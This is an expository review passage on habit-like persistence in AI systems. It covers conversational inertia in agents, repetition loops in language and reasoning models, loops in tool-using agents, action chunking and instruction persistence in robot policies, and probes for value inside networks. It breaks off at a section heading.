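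In longer tasks, an agent can copy its own earlier responses as if they were demonstrations. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on eight tasks, including mazes, games and web shopping. Qwen3-8B scored 64.9 on average when its context held only the last six rounds, but 54.4 when it held the whole history. In the maze, its score fell from 74 to 39. GPT-4o-mini's average fell much less, from 66.0 to 64.6.

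Wan and colleagues found that each word a model wrote drew heavily on words at about the same position in its earlier responses. As the history grew, the model gave more weight to its own past responses, while the weight on new observations stayed roughly the same. Periodically deleting most of the history raised Qwen's score to 68.9, even though this deleted useful information. Training the model to prefer the actions it chose with a short history raised the score further, to 72.5.

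These scores don't show whether the models copied good and bad responses equally. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that in conversations where users gave new instructions over several turns, models stuck to their earlier reasoning about as strongly when it was poor as when it was good. Value-free repetition predicts this result, but the result relies on the judgments of GPT-4o, another language model, about how closely each answer followed the previous one. The same kind of copying might contribute to loops in generated text.

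### Reward training on top of a default

In reward training, the pretrained model acts as a default policy that mostly reflects what people wrote. The default network in Moskovitz and colleagues' agent, by contrast, kept learning from the agent's own behaviour.

When the pretrained model is also the reference policy, the penalty carries that model's tendencies into the trained policy by multiplying each action's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Frequency would matter even without a penalty, because a model can learn only from the answers it produces. If it writes eight answers to each question and uses a successful method 20% of the time, 83% of these groups of eight will contain at least one example for training to reward. If it uses the method 1% of the time, only 8% will.

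*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that the base model's probability of producing a response strongly affects how easily reward training can teach it. But training can still teach behaviour that the base model almost never produced if the rewards are correct and come often enough.

Experiments with meaningless rewards show how much the default can contribute. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes results in which Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, improved after training with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. Other model families benefited less consistently, though *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains in Llama and QwQ models.

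*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* attributes the effect to the choice of questions. Random rewards can help if all the questions come from a narrow field and the model already gives the correct answers high probability. With a broad mixture of questions, they make the model's answers more random and its performance worse. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain comes from clipping, a common limit on the size of each update. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had.

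This makes it difficult to tell how much of a trained model's preference comes from reward. Suppose a pretrained coding model runs the tests before finishing a task 60% of the time, and reward training raises this to 95%. The odds rise from 1.5:1 to 19:1, so pretraining accounts for a factor of 1.5 and reward training for a factor of about 12.7. But part of the 12.7 could also come from frequency, because the model had more chances to earn reward for running the tests than for doing anything else.

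## Repetition loops in language-model output

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same passage. Suppose a model writing a story produces the sentence "The harbour was quiet that morning." It has a 5% chance of writing the sentence again, and happens to do so. With two copies in its context, the chance of a third might be 30%. After the third copy, the chance of another might be 70%, and after the fifth 98%, by which point the story is unlikely to continue. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and only the text in its context changes.

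When each copy of the text makes the next more likely and none of them achieves anything, a repetition loop looks like a very pure case of value-free repetition. But loops can have several causes, and in some of them repetition doesn't make further repetition more likely.

### Early findings

Whether a model loops depends partly on decoding, the procedure that turns its probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by the temperature. Sampling with a temperature follows the softmax rule with β equal to 1 divided by the temperature, so a temperature near zero is nearly the same as greedy decoding.

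In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 74% of the texts were repetitive, compared with 0.3% of human-written texts. Sampling from the model's full probability distribution almost eliminated repetition, but the texts were often incoherent.

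The model also assigned the repetitive texts far higher probabilities than human writing. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so good text is rarely the most predictable. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 95%, only 0.4% of texts were repetitive. They also noticed that a phrase's probability rose each time it was repeated, even if the phrase was random.

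### Measuring the self-reinforcement effect

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this increase. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. They pasted each one into the model's context up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

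After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. They rose faster and further for real sentences, which were more probable to begin with, than for random words. This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops. It produces sentences that are already probable, and repetition raises the probability of such sentences the most.

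To counter the effect, Xu and colleagues trained the model further on a mixture of ordinary text and artificially repeated sentences. For the repeated sentences, the training target was:

probability of a token in this copy = λ × its probability in the previous copy

With λ at 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have a probability of 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. Under greedy decoding, this training reduced the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%, and the model became slightly better at predicting ordinary text. An earlier method that penalised any repeated token or phrase removed almost all duplicate sentences, but the texts it produced often had little to do with the opening. It also didn't remove the underlying effect, since probabilities still rose when the researchers pasted in repeated sentences.

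### How a model copies earlier text

The best-known explanation of copying involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a circuit of two kinds of head that researchers found in a small model. If the harbour sentence is already in the context and the model has just written "harbour" again, the circuit works like this:

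1. When the model processed the first "was", a previous-token head stored the information that "harbour" came just before it.
2. At the second "harbour", an induction head searches the context for a token that came after "harbour", and finds "was".
3. The induction head raises the logit of "was", so the model is likely to write it next. The same steps then lead from "was" to "quiet".

Each new copy of the sentence adds another place where "was" followed "harbour", so the evidence for copying grows. Larger models use more complicated versions of this circuit.

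Text prediction encourages a model to learn to copy, because names and set phrases often recur in a document. It can also teach the model that repetition tends to continue. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models that learned to write out walks through a graph. Each walk began at a start node and led to a junction with five branches, one of which ended at the goal. In the training data, walks at the start node moved on to the junction 70% of the time, and walks at the junction went back to the start 30% of the time.

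The researchers then replaced one training example in 1,000 with a walk that went back and forth between the start and the junction without choosing a branch. In a model trained on this mixture, the probability of going back rose as a loop continued, approaching 1. Without the looping examples, the probability stayed about the same.

That growing certainty is reasonable given the training data. An ordinary walk makes one round trip between the start and the junction with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and five in a row with probability about 0.0004. Looping walks make up 0.001 of the examples, so a walk that has already made five round trips is more likely to be a looping walk than an ordinary one. The model may be continuing the loop because such text usually continues that way.

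### Switching off heads and neurons

Researchers can test whether a component causes copying by switching it off. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) switched off the 1% and 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads in two models, using randomly chosen heads as a control. It concluded that models need induction heads to recognise patterns in their context. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), switching off induction heads made a Llama model worse at recognising repetitive sequences such as "U Z U Z". These tests used patterns the researchers supplied, so they don't show how much induction heads contribute to loops in a model's own writing.

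In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) studied loops that models had produced themselves. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models and looked for neurons that became more active once the repetition began. Switching these neurons off while the models generated new texts reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching off random neurons had less effect. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that about 70% of the problem has other causes.

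Making the same neurons more active produced loops in texts that had none. In one example, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention. However, stimulating random neurons also caused many loops, so general disruption can make a model repeat itself.

The same repeated text can also have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, had a Pythia model continue ordinary sentences until it looped. They then gave it only two copies of each looping passage, and it continued with the same words. After ordinary text, the model gave the repeated words high probability from the first repetition, and many attention heads each contributed a little to the repetition. When the context contained only the two copies, the probability was lower at first, and a few heads accounted for most of the repetition.

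Two heads were active in both cases, but after ordinary text they became fully active only once the model had repeated the passage twice. Something else may start the loop, and the copying circuit may take over once there is enough repetition to copy. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the study measured which tokens each head favoured but didn't switch any heads off.

### Loops in reasoning models

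Reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering, which gives them more chances to loop. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token passage at least 20 times.

All nine models looped under greedy decoding, and larger models generally looped less. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained to imitate QwQ-32B's reasoning, looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped much more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

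Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is an important cause of looping, and they use the graph to show how. The model easily learns to go back to the start, because its prompt names the start node and it only has to copy the name. The right branch is much harder to learn, because the model has to work out which of the five leads to the goal. If the training walks take the right branch 70% of the time and the model can't tell the five branches apart, it gives each of them 14%. Going back has a probability of 30%, so greedy decoding goes back every time. In a reasoning model, the equivalent might be restating a known fact instead of finding the next step of a proof.

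In this case, the loop can continue without repetition strengthening anything, because the model keeps returning to the same situation, where the same action is still the most likely. Another experiment supports this more directly. Its training walks chose all five branches equally often, so the model had no good reason to favour any of them, but its small errors were consistent. The most likely choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, and the second most likely was the same on 60%. Under greedy decoding, the model never takes its second choice, so having taken it before can't explain why it stayed second.

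For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems likely to cause loops, including long calculations and logic puzzles. The table gives the percentage of responses that looped for five of the open models. The higher-temperature settings also let the models choose from more tokens, so temperature may not account for all of the difference in looping.

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
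|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67% | 50% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 29% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 62% | 22% | 25% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |

At their default settings, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading closed models of 2025, looped on about 5 to 7% of the problems. Most models rarely or never looped on ordinary contest problems at a temperature of 0.6.

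Some of the loops in these figures may be parts of correct answers. Duan and colleagues counted any repeating string of more than 500 digits as a loop, reasoning that no problem needed that many. But one of their sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends with 700 zeros. This ambiguity doesn't affect loops of whole sentences, which were common mainly in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, they occurred in 45% of responses from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but in at most 3% from any model without reasoning training.

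Sentence loops often began when a model kept working on a problem it couldn't solve. The model used words such as "But" and "Wait" more often and rephrased the same ideas before it began to repeat itself exactly. Once it did, its attention increasingly shifted to the repeated text.

### Getting a model out of a loop

Raising the temperature reduces looping in most models, but it doesn't correct the model's learning errors. In the graph task with five hard-to-distinguish branches, a model at a temperature of 1 took 67 steps on average, while one that had learned the task perfectly would have taken 25. Sampling also becomes less effective at breaking a loop once the loop is well established. When Mahaut and Franzon put several copies of a passage in the context, the model mostly kept copying it, even when sampling from all possible tokens.

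Changing the training examples can work better. In the task with five equally good branches, Pipis and colleagues made the training walks slightly less likely to choose a branch they had already visited. The model then stopped revisiting branches under greedy decoding, and its success rate rose from 44% to 100%.

Duan and colleagues interrupted loops with an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer," and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then finished its reasoning in about 80% of sentence loops. Using a detector that looked for warning signs in the model's internal activity, the researchers could intervene earlier, which raised the rate to as much as 88%. A finished response could still contain a wrong answer, and across the models tested, the detector raised false alarms on 24 to 34% of normal responses.

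### Loops in tool-using agents

An agent can also repeat an action, such as calling the same software tool with the same input. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found three or more identical calls in a row in 12% of one model's runs and 29% of another's. In one run, the agent kept sending the command "HEAD NORTH".

Developers usually limit the number of steps an agent can take, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns that an agent without an effective limit may loop indefinitely. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a more specific safeguard, which its developers added after agents repeatedly tried to read a file that didn't exist. If an agent makes the same call three times within its last 20 calls, the software blocks the call and adds a warning to the context. If the agent repeats the call, the software asks the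 user whether to continue. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system for analysing genetic data, a similar reminder stopped 12 of 14 loops.

These loops can occur without self-reinforcement. If a tool returns the same error every time, the agent faces nearly the same situation at each step and may choose the same action for the same reason. A researcher could test whether the earlier calls matter by removing them from the context but keeping the information that the file doesn't exist. An agent that was copying itself should then stop, while one that didn't know what else to do might make the same call again.

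### Comparison with the three accounts of habit

The rising curve that Xu and colleagues measured looks much like the growth of habit strength in Miller and colleagues' rule. But a rat's habit is stored in its brain and lasts from one day to the next, while a loop depends on the text in the context. In a fresh conversation, the chance of repeating the harbour sentence returns to 5%. The model keeps only its general tendency to copy, which is stored in the weights.

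The model also doesn't need to have written the repeated sentences. When Xu and colleagues pasted them into the context, their probabilities still rose. The model was responding to repetition in its input, as the copycat policies did when they could see the demonstrator's previous action. Loops can also end more suddenly than habits. A strong habit takes many contrary choices to overcome in Miller and colleagues' model, but a single inserted sentence often ends a loop.

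A loop would fit cached value better if it depended on past reward. To test this, developers could train a model to produce two phrases equally often but reward one more than the other, then paste each phrase into the context the same number of times. Both phrases would need to be equally probable at the start, because repetition raises the probability of likelier sentences faster. There is little evidence so far. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning looped about as often as a version with some additional reward training, but that training wasn't designed to test this. The small Gemma model favoured the most frequent button over more rewarding ones, which suggests that repetition in the context can outweigh reward.

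Action chunking predicts that a sequence, once started, runs to a fixed end. A repetition loop has no fixed end and often continues until the model reaches its length limit. Each copy of the repeated sentence could still be a chunk, but the model chooses every token separately, with all the earlier text available. Xu and colleagues note that if sampling makes a sentence differ from the earlier copies, the model can stop repeating it. A chunk that ran without feedback would continue with the original words.

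Loops also make it harder to judge whether an agent is pursuing a goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements. Models could take unlimited measurements, though each one added less information than the last. The researchers used the number of measurements as one sign of goal-directedness, much as psychologists look at how long people persist with a task. But they warn that a model may keep measuring because it is stuck in a loop, which happened particularly with weaker models. A researcher could check for this by telling the model the exact height partway through, since a model that was measuring to find the height would then have no reason to continue.

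## Robot policies that carry out actions in chunks

Many robot policies select a whole series of movements and carry it out before using a new observation, whereas a language model chooses one token at a time. Robotics researchers call selecting movements in series "action chunking", a name borrowed from psychology. It is the most literal version of the chunking account in AI, although a robot's chunks form quite differently from a rat's.

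### How a chunking policy works

The policy receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and often a written instruction. From this one observation it predicts the next *k* actions. The robot carries out some or all of them, then the policy takes a new observation and predicts another *k*. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the prediction horizon, the number of actions the policy predicts, from the execution horizon, the number the robot carries out before the policy predicts again. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns images and an instruction into movements.) The execution horizon can be much shorter than the prediction horizon, in which case the robot discards the rest of each chunk.

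The execution horizon limits how fast the robot can react. At 50 actions a second, a robot that executes 25 actions between observations goes half a second without new information. If an object moves at a random moment, the robot continues its old actions for a quarter of a second on average. If the network also takes 0.1 seconds to compute new actions, and the robot keeps executing old ones in the meantime, the average delay rises to 0.35 seconds and the longest to 0.6.

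### What the robot gains

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a chunking method called ACT for a pair of cheap robot arms. For most tasks, a person operated the arms to record 50 demonstrations of 8 to 14 seconds each, and the policy learned to copy them.

Chunking is meant to reduce compounding errors, a common problem in behaviour cloning. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where its next mistake is likely to be larger. A robot that takes 50 actions a second makes 500 separate decisions in a ten-second task, but only five if it carries out actions in chunks of 100.

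Chunks also help with pauses. Suppose a demonstrator holds the gripper still for 49 steps and then closes it. The camera image is the same throughout, so a policy that picks the most common action for that image, one step at a time, will never close the gripper. A chunk that starts before the pause can contain both the wait and the closing. Giving the policy a history of observations could also solve this, but it risks the copycat problem. Zhao and colleagues found that older methods without chunks sometimes paused indefinitely.

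Zhao and colleagues trained policies with different chunk lengths on two simulated tasks, using demonstrations from people or from a script. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, which take two seconds. It dipped slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, where the robot does much of the task from a single observation. Chunking also improved two older methods. On real robots, the complete method put a battery into a remote control in 96% of attempts, but threaded a cable tie in only 20%.

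*Diffusion Policy* (2023) also predicts a sequence of actions. Based on an evaluation on 15 tasks, it lists predicting more actions than the robot executes as one of the critical design choices. *Unpacking the Individual Components of Diffusion Policy* (2024) later found that executing several actions in a row improved performance by 10 to 20% on most tasks, but executing one action at a time worked better on a hammering task that needed quick reactions.

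Newer experiments show the same drawback. *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) reports that chunking policies did significantly worse than their single-step versions when the robot had to line up blocks with moving goal zones. It also reports that a chunking policy performed worst on average when a simulated robot's movements were randomly disturbed.

### Joining one chunk to the next

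Movement is usually smooth within a chunk, but *Noise-Space Attribution and Control of Chunk-Boundary Artifact* (2026) describes recurring jumps where one chunk ends and the next begins. ACT deals with these jumps by temporal ensembling. The policy predicts a new chunk at every step, so the chunks overlap, and the robot carries out a weighted average of all the predictions for the current step. Temporal ensembling raised ACT's success rate by 3.3 percentage points.

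A robot that averages predictions from overlapping chunks uses new observations at every step, but it responds to changes slowly. If each chunk has 100 actions and all predictions have equal weight, only one of the 100 predictions is based on an object's new position at the first step after it moves. At 50 actions a second, it takes a full second for half of the predictions to be based on the new position. ACT gives older predictions more weight, which makes the response even slower.

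Real-time chunking, from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), computes the next chunk while the robot is carrying out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to stop and wait for the network. It also makes the new chunk continue smoothly from the old one. The execution horizon is the larger of a minimum set by the user and the number of steps the computation takes. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) points out that an uninterrupted stream of actions doesn't by itself make a robot react faster. Making chunks consistent could even make the robot slower to change course, because the new chunk has to fit the movement already under way.

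Other methods let the robot respond to changes partway through a chunk. *ActionCodec2* (2026) generates a chunk one action at a time and can insert new measurements between actions. In simulations with randomly varying physics, this method succeeded in 79.0% of attempts, compared with 64.7% for a version that received the robot's state only at the start of each chunk. When the objects moved, the robot grasped them 46.2% of the time, compared with 27.6%.

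### Choosing how long to commit

A robot can safely move its arm across an empty table without looking, but may need to look often while inserting a plug. Several methods from 2026 therefore vary the execution horizon from chunk to chunk. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) estimates a suitable horizon from the network's attention weights, which it treats as a sign of confidence. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also uses attention, and cuts the chunk where the spread of attention levels off. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats the chunk as a draft and has the robot execute only the opening part that passes consistency checks.

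*Continue or Replan?* (2026) instead learns the length from experience. A policy repeatedly decides whether to continue with the chunk or look again, and training adjusts these decisions according to whether the robot completes the task.

### Why chunks help cloning

Researchers disagree about why chunking works so well. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports the original explanation with theory, arguing that chunks make the learned policy more stable and can prevent errors from growing exponentially.

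Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, used twelve manipulation tasks to test what happens after a small error is added to one action and the policy either replays the rest of the chunk or replans. The error clearly shrank in few situations either way, and replanning seldom turned a growing error into a shrinking one. Goyal concludes that compounding errors can't be the whole explanation.

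*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit of chunking to the use of older observations. The tenth action in a chunk depends on what the robot saw nine steps earlier, when it had drifted less from the demonstrations. The policy may predict the demonstrator's action better from that older, more familiar view than from the current one.

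Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that human demonstrators' actions often depend on more than the current view, as in the example of the pause, and that a policy without a long memory can copy such behaviour better in long chunks. In their experiments, this mattered much more than compounding errors. Once a policy had enough history, long chunks no longer helped, and the policies that took in new observations most often performed best.

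If Zeng and colleagues are right, chunking partly makes up for a policy's lack of memory, and developers may need it less as policies improve. In Dezfouli and Balleine's account, animals form chunks to save time. Saving time is also a reason to use chunking in robots, because large networks are slow to run.

### Values for whole chunks

In reinforcement learning, a critic can assign a value to a whole chunk instead of a single action. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) does this with recorded data. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, the target for the value of a chunk of *n* actions is:

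Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) → r₁ + … + rₙ + V(s′)

Here s′ is the state after the last action and V is the value expected from there. A reward therefore affects the value estimate *n* steps back in one update, instead of one step back as in ordinary Q-learning. *SEAR* (2026) notes that with a chunk length of 1, the method reduces to ordinary value learning.

Ordinary methods can also add up several rewards, but they credit them all to the first action. Suppose a robot in a recording reaches for a cup correctly and then knocks it over. The ordinary method lowers the value of the reach, while a critic for chunks lowers the value of "reach, then knock over" and can still give a high value to another sequence that starts with the same reach.

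The proof that this target is unbiased assumes that whoever produced the data chose each sequence from its first observation alone. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) analyses the bias that arises when later observations also influenced the choice. Suppose the recorded robot always watched a rolling ball, then moved left or right to catch it. In the data, "wait, then left" and "wait, then right" both always succeed, but a robot that commits to one of them in advance will miss whenever the ball goes the other way. Dezfouli and Balleine's rule for forming chunks also takes into account this expected loss from not checking.

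Longer chunks don't always improve performance, even when only the critic uses them. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), chunks gave the critic more information about which goal the agent would reach, but performance peaked at moderate lengths. Decoupled Q-Chunking lets the critic evaluate long chunks while the policy carries out shorter ones, with both lengths fixed across situations.

These critics fit Morris and Cushman's description of a chunk, in which the sequence has a value but its elements don't. But the value is cached, whereas in Dezfouli and Balleine's account a planner chooses the sequence. A robot that selected chunks by cached value could keep choosing a chunk after its outcome had become worthless. It would then be insensitive to the change both while carrying out a chunk and when choosing the next one, and the second insensitivity would last until it learned new values.

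### How similar are a robot's chunks to an animal's?

Robot action chunks and habits in rats are both described as running to the end without evaluation, but robots can fit this description better. A queued action can't depend on anything the robot's cameras have recorded since the policy predicted it, whereas Smith and Graybiel's experiments suggest that the brain monitors a habit as it runs.

Robot chunks differ from a rat's mainly in where they come from. A rat's chunks form with practice, so overtraining should make its behaviour more chunked. A developer usually sets a robot's chunk length before training, so even an untrained policy produces full-length chunks, though the movements are useless, and more training doesn't lengthen the robot's execution horizon.

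Robots also don't store their chunks as units. The policy generates each chunk from the current observation, so two chunks are rarely identical, whereas a rat that has learned "go to the tray, then press" repeats the same sequence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a chunk could correspond to something like grasping the corner of a sweet wrapper, but fixed-length chunks end every *k* steps, wherever the arm is. The method in *Continue or Replan?* is closer to animal learning because experience determines the boundaries, though it still doesn't store sequences.

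Temporal ensembling and feedback within the chunk both make these policies less like habitual action chunking, because they let the robot respond to new observations before the sequence ends. A policy that predicts 30 actions but replans after each one never commits to more than one action at a time.

### A devaluation test in mid-chunk

The chunking account makes a precise prediction for robots because the experimenter knows where each chunk starts and ends. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch a tin of soup, but to leave it alone when a red light marks it as spoiled. The robot carries out 25 actions per chunk, at 50 actions a second. While the arm is moving towards the tin, the experimenter turns on the light either just before the policy takes an observation or ten actions into a chunk.

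If chunking is the only cause of insensitivity, the robot should stop reaching at once when the light comes on at a chunk boundary. When the light comes on mid-chunk, the robot should carry out the remaining 15 actions, which take 0.3 seconds, and then stop. These predictions ignore computing time, which would add the same delay in both cases. The experimenter could run the same test with a change of goal by switching the instruction from the soup to another object.

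If chunking causes the delay, emptying the queue of planned actions when the light comes on should remove it, and changing the execution horizon should change its length. The arm needs to be in the same position in both conditions, since turning back may be harder once the gripper is close to the tin. If the robot keeps reaching after its next observation, something other than the chunk is the cause.

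Nobody seems to have run this complete test, but several groups came close in 2026.

### Changing the scene or the instruction

In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed a simulated scene while a robot was reaching for an object, such as by moving the object or shifting the camera. They compared each run with one that had the same actions up to that point but no change to the scene. The change lowered the task completion rate of all fourteen policies they tested, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Having the robot look at the scene more often affected the results, but the change reduced success at every interval they tried, so outdated queued actions can't explain the whole loss.

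*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) added a third run in which the change was already in place when the robot began the instruction. In a small exploratory part, the change was a new instruction, which is close to the goal version of the mid-chunk test. On average, ten policies completed the new task 9.4 percentage points less often when the instruction arrived during the movement than when they had it from the start.

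| Policy | Actions executed per observation | Effect of receiving the new instruction mid-movement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 20 | 0.0 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 19 | −14.3 |
| UniVLA | 12 | −17.4 |
| FLOWER | 10 | −3.4 |
| MoDE | 10 | −3.6 |
| π0.5 | 5 | −4.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1 | −8.7 |
| GR-1 | 1 | −25.0 |
| Seer-Large | 1 | −17.9 |
| RoboFlamingo | 1 | 0.0 |

The four policies that replan after every action lost 12.9 points on average, and the six that carry out chunks lost 7.2. This difference could easily be chance, with only 13 to 29 cases per policy, but it doesn't support the idea that chunks caused the loss. Chunks also delay the robot by at most 20 actions, which should rarely matter because it had up to 360 steps for each instruction. GR-1 and Seer-Large, which lost the most, plan from their last ten camera frames, so they may have been continuing a movement shown in those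 frames. But across all ten policies, only 4 of the 38 failed runs ended with the robot completing the old task instead.

The timing of the changes also wasn't designed to test chunking. Pakdamansavoji usually introduced them when the gripper came within 6 centimetres of the object, regardless of where the policy was in its chunk. He did empty the queue in some runs, but mainly for changes to what the robot saw. Under those changes, emptying X-VLA's queue lowered its success by 4.7 points, presumably because the queued actions had been chosen from the last clear view.

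### When the old goal outlasts the chunk

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, found much stronger persistence in π0 and π0.5, two widely used robot models. The robot was told to fetch one of two identical bowls, and then the instruction changed to the other bowl. When the instruction changed at the very start, π0.5 fetched the new bowl in all 40 trials. When it changed at step 10, π0.5 fetched the new bowl in 18 of 40 trials, and when it changed at step 20 or later, in none of 520. The gripper usually didn't close on a bowl until around step 40 or later.

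The policy took a new observation every five steps, and these instruction changes also came at multiples of five, so they fell on chunk boundaries. The new instruction should have affected the next chunk. In another set of trials, the instruction changed mid-chunk, for example at step 32, two steps after an observation. In those trials, π0.5 succeeded 1.2% of the time, completed the old task 71.9% of the time and stalled in the rest. Emptying the queue raised success to 5.0% at most. Chunking predicts a delay of three steps in these trials and none at the boundaries, but the robot usually carried on with the old task until it had delivered the wrong bowl.

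Li and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, each of which had a single instruction from start to finish. Once the arm is clearly heading for one bowl, the camera images show which task it is doing, so the instruction adds no information. They prove that a policy that ignores the instruction from then on does just as well in training as one that follows it.

Their measurements fit this explanation. At step 10, a probe of π0.5's processing of the images alone could already identify which bowl the robot was fetching. By step 20, changing the instruction barely affected the direction the robot moved. In other tasks, where the robot had to pick up the same bowl but put it somewhere else, π0.5 followed every change of instruction up to step 40. The arm's position had shown which object the robot was fetching but not yet where the robot would put it.

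*DeRail* (2026) tested five policies and always emptied the queue and cleared any stored history when the instruction changed. The policies still succeeded less often the later the change came. On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 23.3% of attempts when the change came at steps 9 to 15, but in only 0.8% at steps 21 to 27. *DeRail* also trained a policy to obey the instruction "remain still". When this instruction came during a movement, the policy often failed to stop, especially if the gripper was already close to an object. The instruction is similar to devaluation, since it removed the robot's reason to pick the object up.

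The new instruction often still has some influence on the policy. DeRail compares the actions the policy predicts under the new instruction with those it predicts under instructions for competing tasks, then exaggerates the difference. When the instruction changed at steps 15 to 21, this raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6%.

Results vary a lot between studies. In Pakdamansavoji's small test, π0.5 completed the new task in 92% of cases even when the instruction changed mid-movement. The studies used different tasks and probably different training data, which matters if the demonstrations cause the problem. *ReSteer* (2026) likewise found that policies respond worse to new instructions when the movements for different tasks overlap little in training. Li and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training π0.5 on examples where the instruction changed partway through. The policy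 followed 85.2% of late changes after ordinary behaviour cloning on this data, and 92.1% with a modified network.

This kind of persistence resembles the policy confounding in Suau and colleagues' maze, where the agent's location revealed the goal. It is closer to value-free repetition than to chunking. The robot continues at every new observation because the demonstrators nearly always continued in that situation.

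## Looking for value inside trained networks

Different kinds of training can produce the same action probabilities, so watching a frozen agent may not reveal why it acts as it does. Researchers can also examine what the network computes before it acts, where the three accounts predict different things:

- If the network acts on cached value, some internal quantity should track the reward it can expect, and changing that quantity should change its choices.
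- Under value-free repetition, its tendency to take an action should follow how often the action occurred in that situation during training, even when every action earned the same reward.
- If it acts in chunks, its internal activity at the start of a sequence should determine the later actions, and observations that arrive partway through shouldn't change them.

Attention heads that copy earlier text can also make a language model repeat its choices. An experimenter looking for habits stored in the weights therefore has to keep the model's earlier choices out of its context.

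### Probes, patching and steering

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute from an input. Llama 3 70B, for example, passes 8,192 of them from layer to layer for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to estimate something, such as the reward to come. Researchers fit the weights on situations where they know the answer, then test the probe on new situations. The weights also define a direction, and shifting the activations in that direction raises the probe's estimate.

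Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose a robot reaches for a bowl on the left in one run and on the right in another. If copying one layer's activations from the second run into the first makes the robot reach right, the choice depended on information in that layer.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the network runs. If a direction represents the reward behind the left door, adding it should make the agent choose that door more often. Researchers can also delete a direction, so that later layers can't use the information it carried.

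A probe can show only that information is present. Patching, steering and deletion can show whether the information affects what the network does.

### Reward that a probe can read but the network doesn't use

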